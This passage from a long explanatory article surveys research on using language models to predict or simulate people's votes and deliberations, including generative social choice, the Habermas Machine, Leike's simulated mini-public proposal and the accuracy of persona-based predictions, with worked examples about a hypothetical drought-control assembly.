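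The process had a clearer advantage in proportionality. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have done better, by a common threshold, with a statement from the rival slate. The largest such group had five members for the process's slate and nine for the simpler one, both below the 20 needed for a violation. This comparison covers only five alternative statements, not every possible statement as the theorem does.

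The survey also leaves the individual predictions that guided the search largely untested, because the 100 people whose opinions produced the slate never rated it. The 84 per cent figure shows that the statements suited Americans in general, but a stand-in for a particular assembly would need to predict the reactions of that assembly's members correctly.

### When the answers are only roughly right

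The original theorems hold only if both queries are exact, and an average error of 0.93 points is far from exact. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the queries are inexact.

They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate, so that each person controls an equal share of the words. In one experiment, 80 people shared 160 words, so a ten-word statement needed five supporters. One of the resulting slates ended with the one-word statement "Disappointing."

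Four numbers describe the errors:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | Largest error in any predicted rating |
| δ | Largest shortfall in the ratings that supporters give a generated statement |
| γ | Smallest share of the best statement's supporters that a generated statement attracts |
| μ | Share of the permitted length within which the model effectively searches |

With exact queries, β and δ are 0, and γ and μ are 1. The μ term is there because GPT-4o often wrote statements well below the word limit.

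Their new process starts by looking for statements that people would rate at the top of the scale, then lowers the required rating step by step. At each level it tries different lengths and adds any statement with enough supporters for its length. Boehmer and colleagues proved that a group can have a legitimate complaint about the result only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times as large as it would have to be with exact queries, and its members' own statements fall more than 2β + δ points short of the threshold θ.

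Suppose β and δ are both 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8. With exact queries, 20 people out of 100 could claim a statement that used a fifth of the words. The weaker guarantee covers only groups of 32 or more, and only when all members rate some alternative at θ or higher and rate the statements they receive more than three points below θ. The prediction error β counts twice because the model's predicted rating can be too low for the statement the group wants and too high for the one its members receive.

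The paper proves that with queries this inaccurate, no algorithm can guarantee a loss in ratings smaller than 2β + δ, and that the increase in group size is also close to the best possible. The process doesn't require the size of the errors as an input, but anyone relying on the guarantee needs to know it.

β is hard to measure because it is the largest error across all people and statements. Fish and colleagues' 0.93 is an average, so errors on some statements could be much larger. A single error of three points on their scale of 0 to 6 would make 2β equal to 6, and the guarantee would then rule out nothing. A builder can test a few hundred predictions, but not every statement a language model might write. Real performance is probably better than the worst case. In Boehmer and colleagues' simulations with artificial voters and random errors, the slates were much more proportional than the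 theorem requires.

They also built a working version with GPT-4o and tried it on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city. Its slates scored higher on average than those of four simpler methods on all four sets, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. The scores came from a second GPT-4o predictor, and no reviewers or residents rated the slates.

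Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes to produce, which is too slow when a pump has failed, although faster models will shorten the time. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) deals with the scaling problems of simulating people for every user request.

### Writing one statement for everyone

A slate describes the range of opinion in a group, but a control system needs one decision. Several systems use predicted reactions to write a single statement that a whole group might endorse.

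In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked small groups of people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A second model, called a reward model, then used each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each candidate. The system showed the group the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement.

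The prediction step had a small but statistically significant effect on how participants rated the statements. They agreed more with the selected statements than with statements from the same fine-tuned model without selection. This improvement was about 30 per cent as large as the improvement from fine-tuning the model rather than prompting it with a few examples.

The statements depended on the particular group. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members' agreement with the statement averaged 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of members whose opinions the model had read, though they rated its quality about the same. When a group had started out divided, a candidate statement won at least mild agreement from every member in 41 per cent of rounds.

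The Habermas Machine replaced the average with a simulated election. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain, mostly in groups of five. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion. The machine then generated 16 statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings using Schulze's method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities.

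The researchers chose this rule because very similar options don't split the vote under it, and 16 drafts from one model are often very similar. But Schulze's method is one of the rules that Kahng and colleagues proved to be fragile when the votes are predictions. The design limits this risk by adding a real vote. In the main experiments, participants saw several statements, each the winner of its own simulated election, and ranked them. The machine returned the winner of this vote to the group, collected written criticisms and repeated the process with revised statements. Participants therefore chose among the statements they saw, but only after the predictions had eliminated most of the drafts.

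In a separate comparison, one member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. The group preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were members of the public with brief training, so the result doesn't show how the machine compares with professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. A further experiment, in which some revisions ignored the criticisms, showed that the criticisms had helped improve the statements.

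Those gains depended on information that didn't exist when the machine made its first predictions. After 30 per cent of rounds, participants also reported that they had moved closer to the group's opinion. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. A system that acted on its first predictions would have missed both the criticisms and these changes of mind.

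Sixteen drafts are also a tiny sample of the statements a group might prefer. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) studied how to guarantee a good choice from infinitely many possible statements. They used a condition called the proportional veto core, which gives every group blocking power in proportion to its size. If 30 per cent of people all prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible statements to the chosen one, they can block it. Their algorithm samples people and statements and, with high probability, finds a statement that approximately meets this condition. They proved that no algorithm can do so with fewer queries. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness rule to each word or word fragment as the model writes it, instead of choosing among finished drafts.

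### Filling in missing votes on Polis

Prediction can also supplement votes that people have already cast. Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win support across the groups. The governments of Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted Polis. When a discussion attracts hundreds of statements, few people vote on all of them, so most of the possible votes are missing.

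In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues, several of whom worked on Polis, described how a language model could fill in missing votes by using a participant's votes on some statements to predict whether that person would agree with another. They listed six uses for language models on the platform, from the most feasible and least risky to the most speculative, and put vote prediction last. They argued that people should keep evaluating the models' output, which Polis makes easy because participants can vote on generated statements.

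Boehmer and colleagues later checked their two GPT-4o predictors against real Polis votes from a 2018 discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 residents had suggested improvements to the area and voted on them. They tested the predictors on the 51 people who had voted for at least five statements by others and against at least five. Each predictor used a person's own comments to estimate how much that person would approve of five statements they had supported and five they had opposed. Each predictor gave the supported statements a higher average score than the opposed ones for 84 per cent of the people.

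This is encouraging, since the predictors were given only what people had written. But the test is easy, because a predictor passes if the average of five scores exceeds the average of five others by any amount, even if the predictor gets several of the ten votes wrong. The 51 participants were also unusually active, and people who write less would give a model less evidence.

### Why the winning proposal looks better than it is

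Most of these systems generate several proposals and keep the one with the highest predicted approval. That prediction is then too high on average, even if the predictor is not biased towards any proposal. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose the drought system writes 16 emergency plans. Their true approval, *T*, and the predictor's error, *E*, are unrelated, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system has only the predicted score, *P* = *T* + *E*, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

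The highest of 16 random draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winning plan's expected predicted score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. True approval and error contribute equally to the variation in *P*, so on average half of the winner's score is error, and its expected true score is about 1.25.

| Plans written | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true score | True score with a perfect predictor |
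|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing by predicted approval is still worthwhile here, because 1.25 is much better than the 0 that a random choice would give. But treating the predicted score as a measure of support is dangerous. If the assembly let the system act alone whenever predicted approval exceeded 2, the system could usually meet that condition by writing 16 plans, and almost always by writing 1,000.

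A builder who knows the size of the errors can correct for them, in this example by halving the predicted score. Averaging over several people also helps if the errors are independent. With five members, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1, the winner's expected predicted score falls to 1.93 and its expected true score rises to 1.61.

Averaging predictions cannot remove errors they all share, and shared errors are likely when one model makes every prediction. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably, so they made their predictor subtract points for lack of detail. An error that nobody notices would remain. Suppose one plan in every thousand contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its predicted score and nothing to its true approval. Among 16 plans, the phrase will rarely appear, and the winner's expected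 true score is still about 1.2. Among 1,000 plans, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains the phrase, and if one does, it will almost certainly win. The expected true score drops to about 1.0, so the longer search produces a worse plan on average.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. Fish and colleagues measured the 0.93-point error on five example statements that GPT-4o had written before seeing anyone's opinions. They chose the statements on the final slate by searching for high predicted ratings, which favours statements whose ratings are overestimated. In another test, a single generated statement beat all four statements written by members of a small group 61 per cent of the time, based on the predicted rating of the least satisfied member. The best of four generated statements did so 79 per cent of the time. But they used the same predictor to choose the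 best statement and to score the comparison, so some of that improvement may be prediction error.

Boehmer and colleagues avoided this by scoring their slates with a second predictor, which used different prompts and longer reasoning. In the example of the 16 plans, if the two predictors' errors were unrelated, the winner's average score from the second predictor would be 1.25, the correct figure. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it would be about 1.9. Both of Boehmer and colleagues' predictors ran on GPT-4o. In the Bowling Green test, each was wrong about eight of the 51 people, and both were wrong about four of the same people. If their errors were unrelated, that overlap would be about one person. The sample is small, but it suggests that the second predictor was only partly independent of the first.

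The surest remedy is to have people rate the winning proposal, as they did in the abortion survey and with the Habermas Machine. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommended letting participants vote on the generated slate alongside statements written by participants. The group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements showed that it violated balanced justified representation. This protects the group even if the language model's answers are badly wrong, but only against alternatives that someone has written down, and it requires another round of voting.

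## Simulating the discussion as well as the vote

Counting predicted votes leaves out the discussion, which can reverse a majority, as it did in the British and South Korean deliberative polls. In another such poll, of 175 registered Pennsylvania voters, support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 per cent, and support for military aid to Taiwan if China invaded rose from 35 to 69 per cent, according to Stanford University's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization in Groundbreaking Deliberative Polling®*. A virtual democracy that perfectly predicted everyone's first answers would have been wrong about the final majority on both questions.

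If discussion moved everyone in a regular way, a builder could fit models to people's earlier opinions and add a correction. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used Kendall's τ to measure how far real deliberations depart from this. It compares the order of every pair of people before and after the event. Ignoring ties, τ is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs.

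Suppose four members of the drought assembly rate "industry first" from 0 to 10, and then discuss it:

| Member | Before | After, if all move halfway to the average | After, if members change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Hugo | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ines | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Jon | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The ratings after the discussion are 3, 4, 6 and 7 in both cases, but τ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, where three of the six pairs of members swap order. In the second case, a correction that moved every member halfway to the average would give the right spread of opinion but the wrong rating for all four members.

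Goyal and colleagues examined two online deliberative polls on technology policy, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. On 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other, deliberation reshuffled opinions more than repeating the survey did in the control groups. The control groups also received no briefing material, so the difference reflects the whole event, not just the conversation. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together, whereas deliberation narrowed disagreement on some issues and widened it on others.

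A builder who cares only about the total could ignore the reshuffling if the average shift were predictable. In a third event, Goyal and colleagues used language models to classify 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, especially when the speakers justified their views well. New information had no comparable effect. These are correlations, but they suggest that the shift depends partly on what people say to one another. Models fitted to earlier votes have no data on those conversations.

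### A mini-public of language models

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) described a way to simulate the discussion as well as the vote. Leike, then at OpenAI, started with the choices a chatbot has to make, such as how ChatGPT should respond when a user asks for a racist joke or an opinion on abortion. Later systems might help decide which research to pursue or which medicines are safe enough to approve. People with the same information can disagree about such questions. Leike observed that technology companies were mostly settling them alone, and feared that commercial incentives would determine the answers if nobody built a better process.

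His proposal has four steps:

1. **Collect questions of value.** Hired reviewers pick out chatbot conversations that involve controversial statements, grey areas in the company's content policy or debatable default behaviour. They leave out mathematics and plain questions of fact.
2. **Record people deliberating.** People from varied backgrounds discuss these questions and try to reach a decision or a compromise. AI assistants research the subject, write a neutral briefing and answer factual questions.
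3. **Train a language model to imitate them.** Each participant writes a page or two about what shapes their views, such as their upbringing, politics, firm moral beliefs and formative experiences. The model learns to produce that person's side of the discussion from this text.
4. **Simulate new deliberations.** Copies of the model, each with a different background, discuss a new question using the same tools as the human participants. An aggregation rule then turns their conclusions into one answer.

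Leike wanted the AI to do as much of the intellectual work as possible, leaving people to contribute their values. He preferred written backgrounds to demographic labels because people of the same age, sex and class often disagree. Written backgrounds also help when recruitment is unrepresentative. If too few of the recorded participants are elderly or rural, the builder can add more such backgrounds to the simulation, although the model will have had fewer examples of those people to learn from.

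To show how people might use the system, Leike imagined an objection button beside every ChatGPT answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the whole discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the user could keep the result private and discard it, or send it to human reviewers, who might add it to the training data. Every objection would get the same consideration, whereas in an ordinary complaints system most of the feedback comes from the people who complain most.

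The argument for simulation is that it is cheaper and faster than convening people. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company could pay for one to write the general principles an AI should follow, but not to judge each of the millions of examples used in training. He also estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap model at the time, produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the American minimum wage. At $7.25 an hour, that means a dollar spent on the model would buy as much text as the typist could produce in about 28 hours.

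That estimate leaves out reading. Each simulated participant has to read the conversation so far before replying, so in a discussion of 100 turns of 100 words each, the participants write 10,000 words but read 495,000. Even if this made the simulation fifty times more expensive, it would cost next to nothing compared with a real mini-public. Speed is a harder limit for the drought system. Leike expected simulations to take minutes or hours. Because speakers have to wait for one another, extra computers can run more discussions at once but can't shorten any single one by much.

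Leike meant this as a way to approximate human decisions with far fewer resources, for the vast number of small decisions that no group of people could review. He did not offer it as a replacement for human decisions or democratic institutions, and he thought people should always take part in the important decisions.

### Scoring the simulation and counting its votes

Leike considered three ways to measure whether the imitation works. The standard machine learning test is how well the model predicts the participants' recorded words, but this mostly rewards matching their phrasing, which hardly matters here. Participants could also rate how well the model expresses their values and reasoning. The measure closest to the real goal is whether simulated and real mini-publics reach the same decisions on the same questions.

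Comparing the simulation's verdicts with those of real mini-publics is also the most expensive measure. At $200,000 per mini-public, twenty comparisons would cost $4 million. If the simulation matched sixteen of the twenty verdicts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Leike wanted such checks to continue after the system was in use. For these checks, the simulated participants must have the backgrounds of real people, who can then hold the same discussion themselves.

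Leike left the aggregation rule open and discussed several candidates. For example, the simulated participants could talk until they reach a compromise, with AI suggesting options that people would have overlooked or dismissed too quickly. But language models may agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of simulated people ended in agreement more often than the human groups they were imitating. A builder could also make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than the real ones, though Leike recognised that this would make them less faithful.

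A vote among simulated people who have read all the discussions is simpler, but a majority with a mild preference can defeat a minority that cares strongly. Quadratic voting addresses this by giving each voter a budget of credits and charging *v*² credits for *v* votes. Suppose 60 assembly members slightly prefer to cut household water first and spend one credit each, while 40 members whose own homes would lose water spend nine credits each. The 40 cast three votes each and win by 120 to 60.

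Real voters have a reason to cheat under this rule, because three votes cost one person nine credits but cost three people casting one each only three in total. Leike pointed out that a builder can prevent simulated voters from trading. But the simulation would have to predict how strongly each person feels as well as which side they take.

Leike also recommended repeating each simulation with different participants and different aggregation rules. If the answer changes between runs, the system should not settle the question alone. A stable answer is weaker evidence that it can, because every run uses the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

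### Leike's doubts about his own proposal

Leike listed several weaknesses, including that nobody can be blamed for a bad decision. Engineers could read the simulated discussion, find out where it went wrong and change the training data or the settings, but no person would have made the decision. In the drought example, residents could still hold the city responsible for installing the system, but they could not ask an assembly member to defend a simulated vote.

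Most people would also have no part in the process. Mini-publics appeal to people partly because anyone might be chosen by lot, whereas the simulation depends on the comparatively few people who made the recordings. Leike thought openness could partly make up for this. If the builder published the discussions, people could check whether anyone had argued their side, or write their own background and see how a simulated version of themselves behaved. But they would still have to rely on complicated technology that few of them understood.

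A faithful imitation of a democratic process can also reproduce its bad decisions. Leike's example was Boaty McBoatface, the winner of a 2016 British online poll to name a polar research ship. He expected language models to fall back on stereotypes, and to do worst with rare opinions and unfamiliar questions.

His most serious technical doubt was whether a model could imitate people changing their minds as they learn about a subject. If it can't, simulating the discussion adds little to a prediction of the members' existing opinions. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, but Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found that six recent models failed to reproduce the opinion changes in a South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear power.

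The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*. He worried that the method would tie the future to the opinions of about a dozen ordinary people from 2025, and that companies might handpick those people to get the results they wanted. Leike's proposal answers the first worry by recording new deliberations and retraining the model as people's values change. But somebody outside the simulation has to decide when to do that and whom to recruit, which gives the companies more of the power that Alexander worried they would misuse.

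### Replacing each person with a smarter AI

Some future questions may be too complicated for ordinary people to judge well, even with a good briefing. More intelligent simulated participants could make better decisions, but Leike noted that people's values tend to change when they become better educated and learn to think critically. The challenge is to improve the participants' reasoning without changing their values.

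In the long run, he suggested replacing each simulated person with an AI that is far more intelligent than a human and closely aligned with that person. Gita's representative would understand water engineering better than any human expert and would use that knowledge to pursue what Gita cares about. The problem of aligning AI with society would then reduce to aligning one smarter-than-human AI with one human, which alignment researchers are already working on.

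The reduction is useful but incomplete. Solving alignment for one person would provide accurate representatives, but someone would still have to decide whose representatives take part and how to combine their rankings. If all 100 members of the drought assembly had perfectly aligned representatives with the rankings given earlier, simple plurality, a run-off and head-to-head contests would still produce three different winners.

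Leike connected the proposal to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But his first version is meant to represent people's present values, and it would reflect moral progress only as people made it.

### Judging a representative by the outcome

A digital representative is a model trained or instructed to speak or vote as a particular person would. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argued in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that matching the person's words is both too strict and too lenient a test of a representative. The obvious standard for such matching is an exact copy, which would make every possible remark with the same probability as the person in every situation.

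Judging a representative by how closely its words match the person's is too strict, because many differences in wording don't matter. If Ines would write "spare the chlorine plant" and her representative writes "keep the chlorine works running", the assembly will probably make the same decision. This standard is also too lenient, because a representative can match almost everything a person says and still lead the group to a different decision. One uncharacteristic remark early in a discussion changes the replies, and the errors can grow from round to round.

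Jarrett and colleagues therefore compared outcomes. Let π be the behaviour of the real participants, π̃ their behaviour after models have replaced some or all of them, and τ the decision procedure. Running the procedure produces an outcome ω, and *Q*(ω) lists how much each participant benefits from it. The gap between the real and the simulated group is:

max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω) | π, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | π̃, τ] )

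E is the average over all the ways the process might go, and *L* measures the difference between the two lists of average benefits. Taking the maximum means the models have to perform well under every procedure and every measure of benefit the builder considers. Exact copies always have a gap of zero. Jarrett and colleagues proved that other models can too, if they differ from the real people only in ways that don't affect anyone's expected benefit.

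Whether representatives are equivalent to the members depends on the range of procedures considered. In the drought assembly, 25 members rank "equal cuts" first, "households first" second and "industry first" last. Suppose their representatives get the first choice right but reverse the other two. If the option with the most first choices wins, "industry first" still wins with 40 votes, so the representatives are equivalent to the members under that procedure. In a run-off, however, the 25 votes go to "industry first" instead of "households first", so "industry first" wins 65 to 35, when the members themselves would have chosen "households first" by 60 to 40.

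Judging representatives by outcomes also makes it easy to represent a member who has little influence. If 52 of 100 members favour one side, changing any single vote leaves that side with a majority. A coin toss would therefore pass as a perfect representative of any one member on that question, even though replacing all 100 members with coin tosses would make the decision random. A test of digital representatives is much more informative if it replaces the whole group.

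### Writing other people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tried both kinds of replacement using records of 1,662 episodes from the Habermas Machine experiments, with 2,290 participants in Britain. In each episode, three to five people wrote opinions, criticised the machine's draft statement and received a revised one. They never saw one another's opinions or critiques, so the discussion consisted only of each person responding to a summary of the group's views.

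The digital representatives wrote only the critiques. For each participant, the model received the question, the draft, the participant's own written opinion on that question, and their opinions and critiques on other questions. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on 462 people who were not in the training data.

One participant supported a tax on large fortunes but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model agreed with the draft and raised the same worry. The smaller one made the generic comment that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well. Without fine-tuning, both models questioned whether the tax was needed at all, which misrepresented the participant's view.

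Models predicted a person's real critiques much better when they received the person's other opinions and critiques in addition to the basic information than when they received only demographic details in addition to it. Adding demographics to the person's writings made almost no difference. This supports Leike's preference for asking people to describe their views in their own words.

The researchers fed the simulated critiques to the mediating model and compared the resulting revised statements with those based on the real critiques. When fine-tuned models replaced either one participant or the whole group, the statements scored about as well with the people whose critiques had been replaced. Scores were significantly lower when the models had not been fine-tuned.

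A separate comparison used PaLM 2, a larger language model, as the judge. The weakest representative fell 13 per cent short of the best possible result when one critique was replaced, and 30 per cent short when the whole group was replaced. In the whole-group test, the larger fine-tuned model did noticeably better than the others. Jarrett and colleagues thought the one-person test was easier because the mediating model tended to disregard unusual critiques. That tendency helps a poor representative pass the test, but it would disadvantage a real participant with an unusual objection.

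No human judged any of the new statements. The benefit scores came from a 1-billion-parameter payoff model that predicts how strongly each person would agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues used it to avoid repeating the whole human study, and acknowledged that the strongest test of a representative is whether people endorse it. The representatives, the mediator and the payoff model were all versions of Chinchilla, so they may share some mistakes.

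Equal scores don't guarantee equal decisions, either. In the earlier example of six assembly members, Femi gave 4 points both to cutting off households for two hours and to cutting them off by rota. If a representative moved the assembly from one plan to the other, Femi's score would stay the same, but the control system would have to operate different valves. The formal definition can detect this change if it includes a measure of benefit that distinguishes the plans, but the experiment used only one measure.

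The biggest difference from the pump failure is that these models were always given the participant's real opinion on the question. They had to predict how that person would react to a draft, which is much easier than predicting what the person would think about an emergency the assembly has never discussed. Jarrett and colleagues named opinion-writing as a next step. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name where agents already write opinions that their users can inspect and correct.

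Jarrett and colleagues intended their representatives for testing and improving decision procedures before real people use them. They said they did not recommend using the representatives in place of people who are accountable for decisions, and that real people should evaluate whatever the simulations helped to design.

### Helping people deliberate or deciding for them

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026, *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*) made a narrower proposal. Simulations would be a "deliberation-making" tool rather than a "decision-making" one, so people would use the simulated arguments but reach their own conclusions.

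The method needs no special training data. A user asks GPT-4o to invent ten people with different stakes in an issue, then asks which perspectives are missing and revises the list. The model divides the characters into small groups, which discuss the values involved, propose policies and weigh their advantages and drawbacks. The characters represent points of view, not particular citizens, so nobody can check a character's vote against a real person's.

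One proposed use is advice in an emergency. Rountree and Gastil imagined a public health official in New Zealand who learns of a new virus and must consider travel restrictions, quarantine and vaccination. A simulation could produce a discussion of these options within minutes. The official might spend an hour editing a five-page summary and then ask the affected communities to respond to it, all within 72 hours. The communities would have something concrete to criticise, and the official would hear their real reactions before deciding.

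An aid of this kind is useful if it raises an argument that the official had missed, even if it predicts the wrong verdict. The official can judge that argument without knowing how many people would accept it. Jang and colleagues suggested a similar role for simulated deliberation, although they had no data to test it. Omissions could still do harm. If none of the simulated residents mentions that the industrial district makes the city's chlorine, a hurried official reading the summary may overlook it too.

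Rountree and Gastil did not test whether their simulations were realistic. They proposed that researchers compare them with real deliberations, for instance by checking whether opinions in a simulated group shift as they do in human groups. Their argument is about how people should use good simulations if they become available.

The same software can be an aid or a stand-in, depending on how its output is used. Leike's objection button is an aid when the result goes to human reviewers, who can reject it. If the result changed ChatGPT's answer automatically, the simulated mini-public would be a stand-in. An aid also becomes a stand-in if an official approves every recommendation without reading it. Rountree and Gastil also suggested that organisations that can't afford an advisory mini-public could simulate one. Officials would still make the decision, but there would be no public deliberation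 for the simulation to assist.

Nobody has time to read a summary when the pump fails at 2 a.m., so an aid to deliberation would have to come earlier. The operators could simulate discussions of many possible failures and bring the hardest disagreements to the next quarterly meeting. If the question of whether the chlorine plant counts as an essential service came up in one of those discussions, the assembly members could decide it themselves.

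## How closely predicted verdicts have matched real ones

Researchers have tested how well predictors identify a group's winning side, its spread of opinion, a given person's view, and the way views change through discussion. Predictors that did well on one of these have not reliably done well on the others.

Suppose the drought assembly would choose "industry first" by 60 votes to 40 tonight, but would reject it by 55 to 45 after a discussion. A model that predicts "industry first" for every member gets tonight's winner and 60 of the individual votes right, but predicts no minority. If a model instead predicts a 60–40 split and assigns the votes to members at random, it gets the split right but only 52 of the individual votes on average. Neither model predicts the reversal after discussion. A model can also be right about nearly nine people in ten and still get the winner wrong, as in the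 earlier example where it predicted liberals slightly better than conservatives.

### The winning side

Errors in predicting individuals' choices often cancel out in the total, as many did in Gudiño and colleagues' Brazilian predictions. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes experiments in which AI-generated choices matched human ones more consistently for the group than for individuals, under several aggregation rules. But errors that all the simulated people share do not cancel out, and Jang and colleagues found some very large ones.

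The researchers had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as each of 640 personas, written profiles of fictional Koreans. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region. The questions came from two national surveys with 3,008 and 2,800 respondents. The model chose between two answers to each question. Where a survey had offered more than two, the researchers kept two contrasting ones.

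| Preferred policy | Real respondents | Personas | Model with no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| Stricter penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 18% |
| Flood and heat defences before renewable energy | 70% | 97% | 1% |
| Renewable technology before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 100% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave benefits | 61% | 100% | 100% |
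| Childcare support before a better curriculum | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Tax benefits for families before cash | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Easier home loans before priority in housing allocation | 53% | 98% | 49% |

The GPT-6-sol personas' answers differed from the survey's by an average of 31 percentage points. The personas preferred the same option as the public on five of the eight questions. The six models tested matched the public on between four and six questions, and tossing a coin would match four on average. The public was fairly evenly divided on the three questions that GPT-6-sol got wrong, but the personas' answers were still far from the survey's. For example, 56 per cent of respondents supported tax benefits, compared with 11 per cent of personas.

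The personas were no better at predicting how demographic groups differ. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in ten. None of the six models matched the direction in a majority of its comparisons. On environmental penalties, for example, personas aged 60 and over were the least supportive age group, but real people of that age were slightly more supportive than those under 30.

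Giving the model each persona's sex, age, education and region reduced the average gap from 41 points to 30. Adding an invented life story did not reduce it further (31 points). The gap was also 31 points when the personas answered the original questionnaires, though only seven questions could be compared. For American personas answering Pew Research Center questions, it was 33 points. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that results like these can look plausible even when they are far from what a real subgroup thinks.

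All of these people were fictional. Someone building a stand-in for the drought assembly could question its 100 real members, which makes a considerable difference to the results.

### The spread of opinion

A model may predict the right winner but still miss most of the disagreement among people. In the original Korean questionnaires, people picked a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for two GPT-6-sol personas.

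Jang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which warned that language models standing in for people can misportray identity groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. This happens partly because the best guess about each member of a group is whatever most of the group prefers. If 60 per cent of retired women in a district prefer one option, a model that always makes the best guess will predict that all of them do, so the most accurate predictions of individuals can give a very inaccurate picture of the group.

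If the model's probabilities were correct, randomly sampling answers in proportion to them would restore the minority answers. Jang and colleagues tried this and still found an average gap of 31 points, so the probabilities were wrong.

Flattening can change the verdict even when the model is right about the majority in every group. Suppose 60 members of the drought assembly live in houses and 40 in flats:

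| Members | Real votes for "industry first" | Real votes for "households first" | Flattened prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in houses | 32 | 28 | 60 for "industry first" |
| 40 in flats | 10 | 30 | 40 for "households first" |
| Total | 42 | 58 | "Industry first" wins 60 to 40 |

Prediction errors hurt people with unusual opinions most. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulated respondents did poorly on rare and idiosyncratic answers, which matter most for studying minority opinion. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that language models are good at average behaviour and bad at outliers, who matter in politics because they influence other people. If a model predicts that ten dissenters agree with everyone else, no aggregation rule can give their views any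 weight, including rules designed to give minorities a proportional share of a slate or a series of decisions.

### A particular person's view

The best evidence that a model can represent individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played games for money. A model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current version, answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey as it predicted each person would, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped questions that substantially repeated the interview.

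| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

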